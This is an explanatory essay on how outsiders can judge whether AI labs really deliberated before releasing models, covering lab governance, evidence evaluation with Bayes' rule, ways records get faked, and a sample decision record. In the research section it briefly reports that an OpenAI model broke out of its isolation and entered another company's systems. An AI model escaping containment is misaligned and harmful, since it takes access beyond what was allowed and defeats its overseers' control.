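# How outsiders can check whether an AI lab really deliberated before releasing a model

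## Who decides to release a model, and what outsiders see

AI labs, the companies that train large AI models, make a release decision for each model: whether to make it available outside the company, delay it, restrict it to certain users or withhold it. The decision matters because a model that helps programmers find flaws in software can also help criminals exploit them, and a model that helps biologists may help someone who wants to make a weapon. Labs therefore say that they weigh the risks before they release anything. The lab makes the choice, though laws in California and the European Union require some of the paperwork.

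Outsiders mostly know this process through three kinds of document. A safety framework is a lab's published policy on which risks it tests for and what must be true before release. A system card comes out with a model and describes the model's tests and safeguards. A risk report is a lab's argument, with evidence, that the risk from its models is acceptable. The lab writes all three, and outsiders can't easily tell a lab that weighed the evidence from one that set a launch date and filled in the paperwork afterwards.

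Deliberation means weighing evidence and objections while the outcome could still change. Whether a lab deliberated is a separate question from whether its model was safe.

### From training to release

Astra, an OpenAI model, is a useful one to follow, because OpenAI wrote about its risks before releasing it.

A new model starts in research, where staff train and test it in computing environments without internet access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, separates this stage from internal deployment, when employees use the model for ordinary work, and from external deployment, which is release. The model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the document.

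OpenAI's hard choices about Astra began during research. In July, another OpenAI model broke out of its isolation and entered the systems of Hugging Face, an outside AI company. On 7 August, OpenAI concluded that Astra might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks, the top level in its framework. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that the company had stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy, and that its largest planned training run was still on hold.

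The paperwork for this stage is new. In September 2026, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to write structured safety documents before they continue any frontier reinforcement-learning run. OpenAI said it was still working towards a full safety case, the kind of evidence-based argument that other safety-critical industries use.

During internal deployment, the model can access the internet and OpenAI's Slack messages and source code. OpenAI monitors the model's behavior there and uses these observations in its release decisions.

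The tests for dangerous capabilities follow OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). OpenAI sets warning scores for its automated tests in advance. Staff run the tests and compile the results into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of OpenAI leaders. The group can conclude that the model has or has not crossed a capability threshold, or it can ask for a "deep dive", such as an attack exercise by human experts or a laboratory study. OpenAI gathered more evidence on Astra. It announced in *Path to Astra*, on 1 September, that the model met the Critical threshold, the first of its models to do so.

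A model over a threshold also needs a Safeguards Report. In it, staff list how severe harm could occur, match each possibility to a safeguard, give evidence of how well the safeguard works, and estimate the remaining risk. The Safety Advisory Group then recommends deployment, asks for more evaluation, or finds the safeguards insufficient and proposes others. It sends its recommendation to OpenAI's leadership, which decides whether to deploy the model.

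In its 2026 *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European law, OpenAI undertakes to document why it considers a model's risks acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would invalidate that justification. This comes close to a decision record, a document written at the time of a decision that states the options, evidence, objections, reasons and who decided. But OpenAI does not undertake to record the options it rejected or the objections it heard.

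### Who recommends, who decides, who oversees

At OpenAI, the CEO or someone the CEO designates ("Leadership" in the Preparedness Framework) makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk. The Safety Advisory Group advises Leadership, which appoints the group's members, for one-year terms, and its chair. Leadership can also decide without the group, and OpenAI states explicitly that the group has no power to "filibuster".

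The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board is responsible for oversight. It can demand reports and review decisions, and the board can reverse those decisions. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) announced that the committee would become an independent board committee under Zico Kolter. Some evidence suggests that it uses its powers. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign site about OpenAI's restructuring, quotes Kolter's testimony in the Musk v. Altman trial that the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models". Kolter has an interest in the committee looking active, but a named person's court testimony, which outsiders got through a lawsuit, is better evidence than a line in a policy.

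The April 2025 version of the Preparedness Framework still seems to govern who decides. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework refers readers to it for details of deployment governance, and in August 2026 OpenAI promised to revise it. The November document makes this a little less clear because, as 日本時事新聞 describes it, the Safety Advisory Group *may* check the decisions at each stage, whereas the Preparedness Framework has the group review every deployment in scope. Anyone judging an OpenAI release should ask who ran the review that cleared the model and who prepared the evidence. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, while OpenAI maintains that the team remains.

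Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff member in charge of carrying out the policy, approve each Risk Report and make the final decision on the deployment plans that follow from it. They then share the decision, the report and the internal feedback with the board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company, so these overseers ordinarily learn of the decision after it has been made.

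Anthropic sometimes argues from marginal risk, claiming that its own models add little to the danger that other developers' models already pose. As an exception, the board and the Trust must both approve the report if this argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead. The extra approval is sensible because "others will do it anyway" is easy to argue but hard to check. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis, also singles out this rule as a special case.

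Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and had revised it four more times by 8 July. Most of the changes did not affect decision-making authority, but version 3.2, which took effect on 29 April, expanded the Trust's role by letting it request outside review of Risk Reports and approve the choice of reviewers, according to Anthropic's (2026) notes on the changes. On 2 December Anthropic (2026) still listed the July version, 3.4, as current. Anyone judging a particular release therefore has to establish which version applied that day, which is tedious but possible because Anthropic keeps the old versions online.

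Google DeepMind is less clear about who decides. In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, the company left approval to "appropriate" corporate governance bodies and gave three councils as examples: its own AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust and Compliance Council. It named no individual as the final decider. The company has since revised the framework, so the relevant version is the one in force on the release date. If that version also leaves the body unspecified, outsiders can ask the company which council met and who on it could have blocked the release.

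### What outsiders can read

Most of the documents along this route stay inside the company.

| Document | What it holds | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Capabilities Report | Test results and notes on how to interpret them | Safety Advisory Group; employees can request a summary of the results |
| OpenAI's Safeguards Report | Routes to severe harm, safeguards, remaining risk | Safety Advisory Group |
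| The Safety Advisory Group's recommendation | Capability level, adequacy of safeguards, reasons | Leadership; employees can request a summary, with limits for highly sensitive material |
| OpenAI's justification for accepting risk | Why the risk is acceptable and when that would change | No stated readership |
| Anthropic's full Risk Report | Threats, evidence, safeguards, overall judgment | At least 200 employees, the board, the Trust; outside reviewers in some cases |
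| Internal feedback on that report | Weak methods and gaps that colleagues found | CEO, Responsible Scaling Officer, board, Trust |
| Anthropic's public Risk Report | The same report with redactions, each one disclosed | Anyone |
| System card | Tests and safeguards for one model | Anyone |

A few outsiders see more than this. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) describes a pilot in which four research organisations served as embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a lab with access to some of its internal material.

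Everyone else relies heavily on the system card, which is mainly a report on the model. Readers can learn how often the model helped with dangerous requests and which filters the lab installed, but much less about the decision to release it. OpenAI promises to publish its "reasoning for the deployment decision" for major deployments, a promise worth holding it to. But it doesn't promise to publish what the Safety Advisory Group recommended, whether leadership followed the recommendation, who disagreed, or when the decision was actually made. A lab that set its launch date before running its tests could publish exactly the same card as a lab that waited for the results.

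Risk reports come closer to explaining the decision to release a model. Anthropic notes that they have much in common with system cards but add structure for presenting its overall assessment of risk, and it commits to explaining in them whether the benefits justify the risks. But it publishes them every three to six months rather than with each release, although a significantly more capable model triggers a separate analysis. The policy also requires Anthropic to look back at certain decisions to deploy models internally between reports and discuss how it made them. This is a rare commitment to describe a decision as well as a model, but the description can be short. In Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026), the section on the review before internal deployment takes up about one page in a chapter of more than sixty.

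Decisions *not* to release are even harder for outsiders to see, because an unreleased model has no system card. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported on 30 November that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep pace. The public knew because the CEO, Dario Amodei, wrote an essay about it. A lab can publicise restraint that makes it look good without disclosing when it overruled its own advisers.

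### Why a good outcome does not prove a good process

If a lab releases a model and nothing bad happens, outsiders can't tell from that alone whether the lab's release process was sound. The model may have been less capable than people feared, or nobody with bad intentions may have tried very hard to misuse it.

A harmless release is weak evidence that the lab deliberated if most releases turn out harmless either way. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 99% of releases are harmless when the lab deliberated and 95% when it did not. An observer who starts out 50% confident that the lab deliberated should move only to 0.99 / (0.99 + 0.95), or about 51%, after a harmless release. A harmful release is stronger evidence, and the observer should drop to 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.05), or about 17%, since the lab may have deliberated and been unlucky. But outsiders who wait for harmful releases get this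 stronger evidence only after the harm has happened.

In 2024, Anthropic reviewed the first year of its policy and found that it had finished one round of evaluations three days late, and that some evaluations lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as letting it reason step by step. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, which may well be right. The three-day delay hardly matters, but the missing techniques were a flaw in the process because the people who relied on those results had weaker evidence than they should have had, even if the models proved harmless.

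A delayed release is, by itself, only weak evidence that a lab deliberated. The lab may be short of computing capacity, or its product may not be ready, and it may cite safety because that sounds better in public.

### Four conditions of deliberation

If outcomes cannot settle the matter, an outsider needs to know what to look for in the process. A lab deliberated about a release if all four of these held:

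1. The outcome was open when the deciders considered it.
2. The deciders had the evidence.
3. People raised objections, and the deciders answered them.
4. Some finding would have changed the result.

Dates are the main evidence of whether the outcome was open. If a lab promised the model to customers and booked the launch before the test results arrived, the meeting that followed was probably a staged process, in which people met and wrote documents about a decision someone had already made. The Preparedness Framework puts testing before deployment but sets no minimum interval between the Capabilities Report and the launch, so a gap of a few hours would comply.

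To count as having the evidence, the person who decides on a release must receive it themselves. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group reviews the reports, but the person who decides only has to be "informed by" the group's recommendations and could in principle read nothing else. Anthropic's rule is stronger on this point because the CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer receive the Risk Report itself, along with the internal feedback.

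Anthropic asks staff to look for weak methods and gaps in the analysis and passes their findings to the board and the Trust, but it does not commit to answering each point. OpenAI documents the Safety Advisory Group's decision and reasoning, but the chair makes any final decision for the group, so leadership could see a single recommendation even if the group split four to three.

The last condition is the hardest to check, because it concerns something that did not happen. It helps if a lab has published a rule in advance. OpenAI's rule for cyber capability requires it to halt further development of a model that reaches the Critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards. The delays that Kolter described also help, since they suggest that the board's committee could change at least the timing of a release. Anthropic has moved away from fixed tests and towards judgment. It concedes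 in its current policy that it cannot say in much detail beforehand which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold, and asks for strong arguments instead. This may be the honest position when the science is moving so fast, but it gives outsiders less to hold the company to, unless the people making the argument write down what would stop the release before the results come in.

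## Testing whether a piece of evidence could be faked

Suppose a lab shows an outsider the minutes of the meeting at which its leaders approved a release. The minutes list the people present, the test results, and two objections with the answers to them. Even minutes this thorough are weak evidence that the lab deliberated. A lab that did would almost certainly have them, but a lab that had fixed its launch date a month earlier could have them too, because somebody can type them up in an afternoon.

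Evidence counts to the extent that a lab which deliberated is more likely to produce it than a lab which did not. The likelihood ratio measures this. It is the chance of seeing the evidence if the lab deliberated, divided by the chance of seeing it if the lab did not. To use it, start with the odds that the lab deliberated (the chance that it did, divided by the chance that it didn't) and multiply:

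new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

This is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief. Odds of 1 are a 50% chance and odds of 4 are an 80% chance. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) builds a theory of disclosure on the same formula. In that theory, a neutral signal is equally likely whatever the truth, so it does not change any observer's belief.

The numbers in this table are illustrative, and the observer starts at even odds.

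| What the observer finds | Chance if the lab deliberated | Chance if it did not | Likelihood ratio | Resulting confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes of the meeting | 0.95 | 0.80 | 1.19 | 54% |
| Consistent accounts in interviews by outsiders | 0.60 | 0.15 | 4 | 80% |
| Both | 0.57 | 0.12 | 4.75 | 83% |
| No minutes | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 20% |
| Accounts that conflict | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.47 | 32% |

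Nearly all of the 83% comes from the interviews. In this example, even an honest lab gets consistent accounts only 60% of the time, because people forget meetings or remember them differently. The interviews are strong evidence because a lab that never deliberated would get consistent accounts only 15% of the time. Its employees would have to invent the same story and keep to it under questions they hadn't seen. Minutes are still worth asking for, since the probability that the lab deliberated drops to 20% if it can't produce any.

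Nobody knows these probabilities precisely, so it helps to vary them. If coached employees could keep their stories consistent 30% of the time, the interviews would have a ratio of only 2, and the combined figure would fall to 70%. With the original numbers, a sceptic who starts at 20% instead of 50% ends at 54%. It is also safer to run the calculation separately for each of the four conditions of deliberation, because a lab can meet some and fail others. For example, the date of a meeting helps establish whether the outcome was still open, but it is little help in establishing whether the person who decided had read the test results.

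### When two documents count as one

Multiplying 1.19 by 4 assumes that, among labs that did not deliberate, employees at labs with minutes are no more likely to give consistent interviews than employees at labs without them. If employees reread the minutes before the interview, that assumption is wrong and 4 is too high.

The assumption fails badly when two documents have the same author. Suppose the person who wrote the minutes also wrote a memo on the risks, and the memo alone has the same chances of 0.95 and 0.80. Multiplying the two ratios gives 1.41, or 59%. Ten such documents would give 85%, which is more than the minutes and interviews gave together, even though one employee could write all ten in a few days.

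The correct calculation asks how likely the memo is *given that the minutes already exist*:

ratio for both = ratio for the minutes × (chance of the memo given the minutes, if the lab deliberated) ÷ (chance of the memo given the minutes, if it did not)

A lab willing to fake the minutes will probably fake the memo as well. If the chance of seeing the memo is 0.98 whether the lab deliberated or faked the minutes, the memo's likelihood ratio is 1, and the observer's probability that the lab deliberated stays at 54%. Extra documents still help somewhat, because a careless faker may contradict the earlier ones, but each multiplies the odds by far less than 1.19.

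The same problem arises when different people work from one draft, or when an outside reviewer repeats what the lab said. Outsiders can check for this by asking whether one person's decision to deceive could have produced both pieces of evidence. An email from a customer about the launch date passes this test fairly well, because the lab would have needed the customer's help to fake it.

### Five ways to fake the evidence

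To estimate how likely the evidence would be if the lab had not deliberated, an observer has to consider how such a lab would produce it. The main methods are writing the records afterwards, backdating them, selecting what to show, staging the process, and gaining influence over whoever vouches for the evidence.

Writing records afterwards means coming up with reasons after a decision and presenting them as the reasons that led to it. Even a memo correctly dated Thursday can cite concerns that nobody had on Monday, when the lab made the decision. People also do this without meaning to deceive, because a messy argument looks tidier in hindsight.

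Fabricating a record may take little work. Delve is a startup that sells software to help companies pass security audits. The pseudonymous writer deepdelver (2026), who works for one of Delve's customers, alleged in *Delve* that the software offered ready-made minutes of board meetings that never happened, which a customer could adopt unchanged. Delve denies faking evidence and says it supplies templates for documenting real processes, according to an article carried by MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange. The allegations are unproven, but if nobody checks that a meeting took place, a company could easily use a blank template to invent the minutes.

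Backdating means putting a false, earlier date on a document. Reed Smith's *Delaware Court of Chancery Rejects Corporate Takeover Attempt Based on Fabricated Documents*, a law firm's account of a court case, describes a man who claimed control of a company called Tracki based on a written consent dated 2019. Forensic experts found that somebody had made it from a consent drafted in 2020. The two documents were identical except for the provisions that gave the man power, which were in a different font. He had also described Tracki as another company's subsidiary for years. A more careful forger would have matched the font, but the man's earlier statements would still have contradicted his claim.

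A lab can deceive people with genuine documents by choosing which ones to show. It might run forty tests and publish only the ten that went well, or release the memo in favour of launching and withhold the memo against it. It can also decide before testing to skip the tests it expects the model to fail.

A staged process is harder to expose than fake minutes, because the records of the meeting may be accurate, so checking them for forgery won't help. The evidence against the lab may instead be early promises to customers or the recollections of an employee who knew the result beforehand. Staging a meeting takes more of senior people's time than typing up fake minutes, and it leaves more witnesses.

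The last method concerns attestations, which are signed statements in which a named party says what claim it checked and how. A lab captures an attester when it gains enough influence that the attester signs without checking properly. The lab may pay the attester's fee, control its future access, or write the conclusions itself. deepdelver alleges that Delve drafted the auditors' tests and conclusions, that the reports were the same from client to client, and that two audit firms handled more than 99% of clients over six months. Delve says that only independent, licensed auditors issue the final reports. If the allegations are true, a hundred of these reports would provide little more evidence than one.

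Evidence is forgeable if a lab that did not deliberate could easily use any one of these methods with little risk of being caught. The estimate depends only on the easiest method. A reliable timestamp rules out backdating, but timestamped minutes are still forgeable if the lab could easily have staged the meeting. An evaluator therefore has to consider all five methods before settling on a number.

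### Cheap talk and costly signals

Economists have studied this problem since the 1970s, mostly in workers, sellers and company managers. Much of what a lab publishes about its own deliberation is what they call cheap talk, meaning statements that the speaker loses nothing by making and the audience cannot verify.

In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) modeled how much such talk can convey when a sender with private information messages a receiver whose response affects them both. The sender in effect reports only which of several ranges the truth falls in. Crawford and Sobel also showed that, under some further assumptions, talk is more informative when the two sides want more similar things.

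Suppose a model's risk can be anywhere from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. A regulator sets restrictions to match the average risk it expects, and the lab wants restrictions 0.1 lower than the true risk would justify. At most two messages can then carry information, "low" for risks below 0.7 and "high" for risks above it. The regulator responds to "low" with 0.35 and to "high" with 0.85, the averages of the two ranges. A lab whose risk is exactly 0.7 wants 0.6, which is halfway between the two responses, so it doesn't care which message it sends. Labs on either side of that cutoff do best by telling the truth. But if the lab wants restrictions 0.25 lower, the cutoff rises to 1, every lab reports "low", and the regulator learns nothing.

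The sentence "we weighed the risks carefully" is even weaker evidence. Every lab wants outsiders to believe it, whether or not it is true, so on its own it has a likelihood ratio of about 1.

Reputation can help a little. Spence (1973) observed in *Job Market Signaling* that people who expect to return to a market have a reason to report accurately now, so that others believe them later. AI labs release models often enough for this to matter. But a lab can only earn a reputation for accuracy if outsiders eventually find out which of its statements were true.

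Spence mainly studied job applicants who are in the market too rarely to build a reputation. Employers can't see directly who is productive, so they look at education. Spence showed that a signal like this separates more productive applicants from less productive ones only if it is easier for the more productive ones to get.

In Spence's example, one group of workers is worth 1 to the employer and the other is worth 2. A unit of education costs the first group 1 and the second group ½. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least *y* units and 1 to everyone else. The less productive workers won't get education if 2 − *y* is less than 1, and the more productive ones will if 2 − *y*/2 is more than 1. Both conditions hold when *y* is between 1 and 2. The employer can then tell the two groups apart by their education, even though in this example education doesn't make anybody more productive.

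Expense alone does not make evidence hard to fake. A lab with a staged process can pay a prestigious firm for a review as easily as an honest lab can, and a two-week delay costs both roughly the same. Interviews are harder to fake if the reviewers choose which employees to question and see them alone. An honest lab loses some working hours, while a lab with something to hide has to coach its staff and hope that nobody reveals the truth by mistake.

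Signals can also be wasteful. In Spence's example, if half the workers are in the more productive group and nobody signals, everyone is paid 1.5. With signalling, even the more productive workers end up with less than 1.5 after paying for their education. Demands for evidence can be similarly wasteful if they keep the people who should be weighing the risks busy with paperwork.

Most records of a release decision fall somewhere between proof and cheap talk, meaning claims that carry no penalty if false. A lab can lie in its minutes, but it may face consequences if a former employee or a court exposes the lie. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* studies this middle ground. If nobody outside the lab will ever compare the minutes with anything else, the lab risks almost nothing by lying in them.

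### Machine-written paperwork

A long, specific memo used to be fairly good evidence that a lab had deliberated. Its author had to understand the tests, think of serious objections and spend days writing, and a lab that had already decided had little reason to do that work. A language model can now draft such a memo in minutes, including objections that nobody raised.

The closest evidence on how this affects readers comes from job applications. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied coding jobs on Freelancer.com, where workers send a short written proposal and a price. Before language models were widespread, a proposal that was one standard deviation better tailored to the job improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as cutting the price by $26. Bids in the sample ran from $30 to $250. Tailored proposals came from workers who put in more effort, and effort predicted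 whether they would finish the job. After language models became widespread, employers' willingness to pay for tailoring fell sharply, and tailoring no longer predicted successful completion.

Galdin and Silbert simulated the earlier market without written proposals to isolate the effect of losing the signal. In the simulation, employers hired workers in the top fifth for ability 19% less often and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often. These results come from a model, so they are less certain than the changes Galdin and Silbert observed directly.

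*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) studied a tool that the same site gave to some of its paying members in April 2023, which wrote a cover letter at the click of a button. After the launch, the correlation between a well-tailored letter and a reply from the employer fell by 52%. Employers couldn't see who had used the tool, so letters written without it lost much of their value too. A lab whose staff really spent a week on a risk memo now has the same problem, because outsiders can't see whether an AI wrote it.

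Employers adjusted by relying more on workers' records on the site. Cui and colleagues found that the correlation between replies and reputation scores rose by 22%. People who judge labs can similarly give more weight to past conduct, though this favours established labs over new ones, just as it favoured established workers.

Cover letters differ from minutes in that an employer with fifty applications has no time to investigate any of them, whereas a regulator looking at one release can ask for emails and question witnesses. Basic minutes were also easy to fake before language models; deepdelver describes Delve's product as templates with practically no AI in it. Language models have probably made a bigger difference to how easily long, detailed documents can be faked. Suppose, for illustration, that a lab that deliberated once had a 0.7 chance of producing a detailed risk memo and a lab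 that didn't had a 0.2 chance, for a ratio of 3.5. If language models raise these chances to 0.9 and 0.75, the ratio falls to 1.2, and an observer who starts at even odds and sees the memo should now be 55% confident that the lab deliberated, instead of 78%.

Trying to detect machine-written text is unlikely to solve this. Cui and colleagues note that current detectors are unreliable, and even a perfect one would have limited use, since an honest lab may use a language model to write up a real meeting. It is more useful to check whether the people said to have raised the memo's objections remember doing so.

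### What silence means

Sometimes a lab keeps its whole decision record private. An observer might assume that the lab has something to hide, and there is a well-known argument for this assumption.

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) uses a box of apples to explain why a seller who can stay vague but cannot lie should reveal what they know. The box can hold up to 100 apples, and the seller knows how many are inside. If the seller says there are at least six, buyers should conclude there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have claimed seven. If the seller stays silent, buyers should conclude the box is empty. The seller therefore does best to reveal the exact number. The same reasoning would push any lab with a decent decision record to publish it.

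The argument needs strong assumptions. Buyers must know that the seller has the information, and they must be able to verify what the seller claims. Milgrom reached the same result and stated explicitly that buyers must also be able to detect that the seller is withholding something. Outsiders can therefore draw conclusions from a lab's failure to release minutes or a dissent memo only if they know that the record exists.

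Milgrom also considered a buyer who has time for only some of the facts. The seller shows the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that everything left out is no better than the worst item shown. If a lab publishes ten results from forty comparable tests, a reader should likewise assume that the other thirty are no better than the worst of the ten, but can do this only if they know the total.

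Silence is weaker evidence of bad news when it might have an innocent explanation. *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) asks why managers withhold information whose release would not hurt the firm's earnings. One answer is that investors can't be sure the manager has any information to release. The lecture slides *Module 4* (Jiang, 2025) work through the mathematics. Investors give a silent manager some benefit of the doubt, and managers with bad news take advantage of this by staying silent too.

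A lab that can't publish a record because it contains hazardous details looks much the same from outside as a manager with nothing to report. Let *p* be the chance that a lab is silent for a legitimate reason, and assume that this reason is equally common among good and bad labs. Let *μ* be the average quality of deliberation across labs, and *F*(*x*) the share of labs with quality below *x*. Every lab that is free to publish and has quality above *y* will publish, and observers will rate a silent lab at *y*, where

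*p*(*μ* − *y*) = (1 − *p*) ∫ *F*(*x*) d*x*, with the integral running from the lowest possible quality up to *y*.

If quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100, then *y* = 100 × √*p* / (1 + √*p*). With no legitimate reasons for silence, *y* is 0, as with the empty box. With a 1% chance of such a reason, *y* is 9. With a 25% chance, it is 33, so the worst third of labs can seem better than they are by staying silent.

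Silence is weaker evidence that a lab did not deliberate when hazardous details force some labs to withhold their records. Suppose, for illustration, that a lab that deliberated would withhold its record 10% of the time and a lab that did not would withhold it 60% of the time. Silence then has a likelihood ratio of 0.17, which lowers an observer's estimate of the probability that the lab deliberated from 50% to 14%. If hazardous details force half of all labs to withhold regardless, the withholding rates become 55% and 80%. The ratio rises to 0.69, and the observer's estimate falls only to 41%.

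Another model, which Verrecchia published in 1983 and Jiang also covers, may fit hazardous details even better. In this model, a firm can always disclose, but disclosing harms the firm. If publishing harms a lab as much as losing 10 points on the same scale, every lab below 20 stays silent, and observers rate silent labs at 10 on average. The greater the harm, the more labs stay silent, and the more mediocre labs are hidden among the bad ones. A lab therefore gains from exaggerating how dangerous it would be to publish its records.

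A lab can also gain from being secretive in general. In *Developing a Reputation for Reticence*, Grubb (2011) points out that how well hiding bad news works depends on the audience's beliefs, especially about how likely the sender is to have news it could share. If a lab routinely withholds harmless records, outsiders will find it harder to notice when it withholds a damaging one. Audiences may also interpret silence too generously. *The Dog that Did Not Bark*, a study of company earnings forecasts, models share prices that don't fully reflect the meaning of silence. In this model, investors read silence as better news than they should, and firms are under less pressure to disclose.

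Jung and Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, suggest that investors can sometimes tell afterwards that managers withheld information. If bad news gets out and managers then release information showing that things are less bad than people feared, they probably had that information all along. Similarly, a lab that answers a leak with a reassuring memo from before the model's release has shown that it could have published at least part of the memo earlier.

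An outside check on what a lab withholds can reduce how much benefit of the doubt observers have to give it. Observers can do part of this check themselves by asking which details are hazardous. Instructions for making a pathogen are hazardous, but a lab has a much weaker excuse for withholding the date of the meeting, the number of people who objected or the name of the person who decided, because those details almost never are.

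## Setting release criteria and writing the decision record

A decision record is most useful to outsiders if the lab wrote down its release criteria before anyone knew the test results. Once the results are in, people who want to launch can find a reason to call almost any score acceptable. A lab that wants others to believe its account therefore needs to finish a criteria sheet before testing begins and write a separate decision record when it decides.

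### Before testing begins

Safety frameworks already contain thresholds, mostly stated in words rather than numbers. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework puts a model in the top tier for cyberattacks if, among other things, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. "Many" is too vague to check against test results. OpenAI also sets warning scores in advance, but it decides whether a model has crossed a threshold through a "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". Some judgment is unavoidable because the tests are imperfect, but it also leaves plenty of room to explain away a bad score. The criteria sheet should therefore give both the score and the action that follows from it.

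Suppose a fictional lab, Marlow, is about to test a fictional model, Tern. Marlow decides that a model able to take control of 20% of well-defended company networks would be too dangerous to offer to everyone. It has 40 practice networks to test on. If it treats a score of 8 or more as too dangerous, a model with a true success rate of exactly 20% would still pass 44% of the time by luck. If it lowers the threshold to 5, such a model would pass only 8% of the time, but there would be more false alarms, because a model with a true rate of 10% would score 5 or more about 37% of the time. Either threshold might be reasonable, but Marlow should choose one before it sees Tern's score, which could bias the choice.

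The number of attempts matters too. If Marlow can run the test three times and report only the lowest score, the 8% rises to 21%. The sheet should fix the number of runs, the exact model version, the tools and time the model will get, and the full list of planned tests. A reader who later sees only ten results can then tell from the list that Marlow planned forty tests.

The sheet should also name the result that would stop the release. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison of labs' frameworks by a research organisation that evaluates AI models, describes commitments to halt development if worrying capabilities appear before suitable safeguards are in place. For a single release, the lab has to define "in place". Marlow writes that if Tern takes over 5 or more networks, the lab will not offer Tern to the public until its filter blocks at least 95% of the attack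 requests in a separate test.

Everyone taking part in the decision should also write down how likely they think the stopping result is, before seeing anyone else's forecast. If they all give it a 1% chance, Marlow has probably chosen a criterion that will never affect the decision. Forecasts become more informative over several releases. Suppose a lab forecasts a 20% chance of a stop before each of ten releases. If the forecasts are accurate and the releases are independent, there is only an 11% chance that none of the ten will be stopped. A lab that never stops may have been lucky, but outsiders should suspect that it forecasts badly or ignores its own criteria.

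A lab will sometimes have a good reason to change the criteria, such as finding that a test is broken. It should then keep the old sheet and note who made the change, why, and whether that person had already seen any results.

### At the decision

The decision record should list the options, including at least one alternative the lab could really have chosen. It should also list the promises the lab had already made to customers, investors or the press, because these are some of the best evidence of whether the outcome was still open.

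The record should show who read which version of which document, because a report that nobody read didn't inform the decision. It should list each objection, who raised it, and how the lab answered it. It should also include the lab's reasons for rejecting the other options and the conditions under which it would reverse its choice. Finally, it should include the names of the people who decided and the time of the decision, although a typed time proves little without independent proof of the date.

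Here is Marlow's record beside one that looks just as complete.

| Field | Marlow's record | An empty record |
|---|---|---|
| Decision and time | Offer Tern only to vetted security firms. 13 May, 16:20. Public launch had been planned for 20 May. | Approve Tern for responsible deployment. May. |
| Criteria | Sheet of 2 April: 5 of 40 networks stops public release until the filter blocks 95% of attack requests. Tern took over 9. The filter blocked 212 of 240 requests (88%). | Tern met the company's rigorous criteria after extensive testing. |
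| Promises already made | Sales told two customers to expect public access on 20 May. Sales will correct this tomorrow. | None that affected the decision. |
| Options | Public release on 20 May; vetted firms only; six-week delay to improve the filter. | Leadership considered a full range of deployment options. |
| Evidence read | The CEO and the head of security read the test report (version 2, 31 pages) on 11 May. The head of product read only the summary. | Leadership reviewed comprehensive results and expert input. |
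| Objections | R. Osei: the filter test used only English. Staff tried 60 requests in other languages on 12 May, and the filter blocked 41. Osei still prefers a delay. | Participants raised concerns about misuse and resolved them through robust discussion. |
| Reasons | Tern reached the stopping result and the filter fell short, so public release is out. Security firms can use Tern to fix flaws now, and Marlow can cut off any firm that misuses it. | The benefits of deployment outweigh the residual risks. |
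| Conditions | End all access if anyone outside the vetted firms obtains it. Reconsider public release when the filter blocks 95% in every language tested. | The company will continue to monitor and improve its safeguards. |
| Deciders | A. Brandt, CEO, decided. L. Okafor, head of security, agreed. | The Release Committee. |

Someone who checks only that each field has an entry would pass both records. A better check is to substitute another model's name and see whether the record is still true. Most of Marlow's record would become false, but the empty one would still fit almost any model at any lab.

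A language model could invent Marlow's record as easily as the empty one, but outsiders can check many of Marlow's entries against other sources. They can ask Osei about the objection, ask the two customers what sales told them, and look up who opened version 2 of the report on 11 May. Marlow also admits that the head of product read only the summary, a detail that a lab inventing a flattering record would have little reason to include. But a lab might invent a small embarrassment to make its record more believable, so the admission is weaker evidence than the entries outsiders can check.

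### What the law requires

Neither California nor New York requires a lab to write a record like Marlow's. The European Union comes fairly close to requiring one, though mostly for its regulator to read.

California's *SB 53* requires large AI developers to "write, implement, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Goodwin's summary, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The framework must cover how the lab defines its thresholds and how it reviews its assessments and safeguards "as part of the decision to deploy a frontier model". A lab therefore has to describe its usual process, but not document how it followed that process for a particular model.

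SB 53 requires a large developer releasing a new frontier model to publish a transparency report that summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and how far outside evaluators took part. The report can be accurate without showing when the lab decided to launch or which options it rejected. Labs may redact some details, but they must keep the unredacted information for five years.

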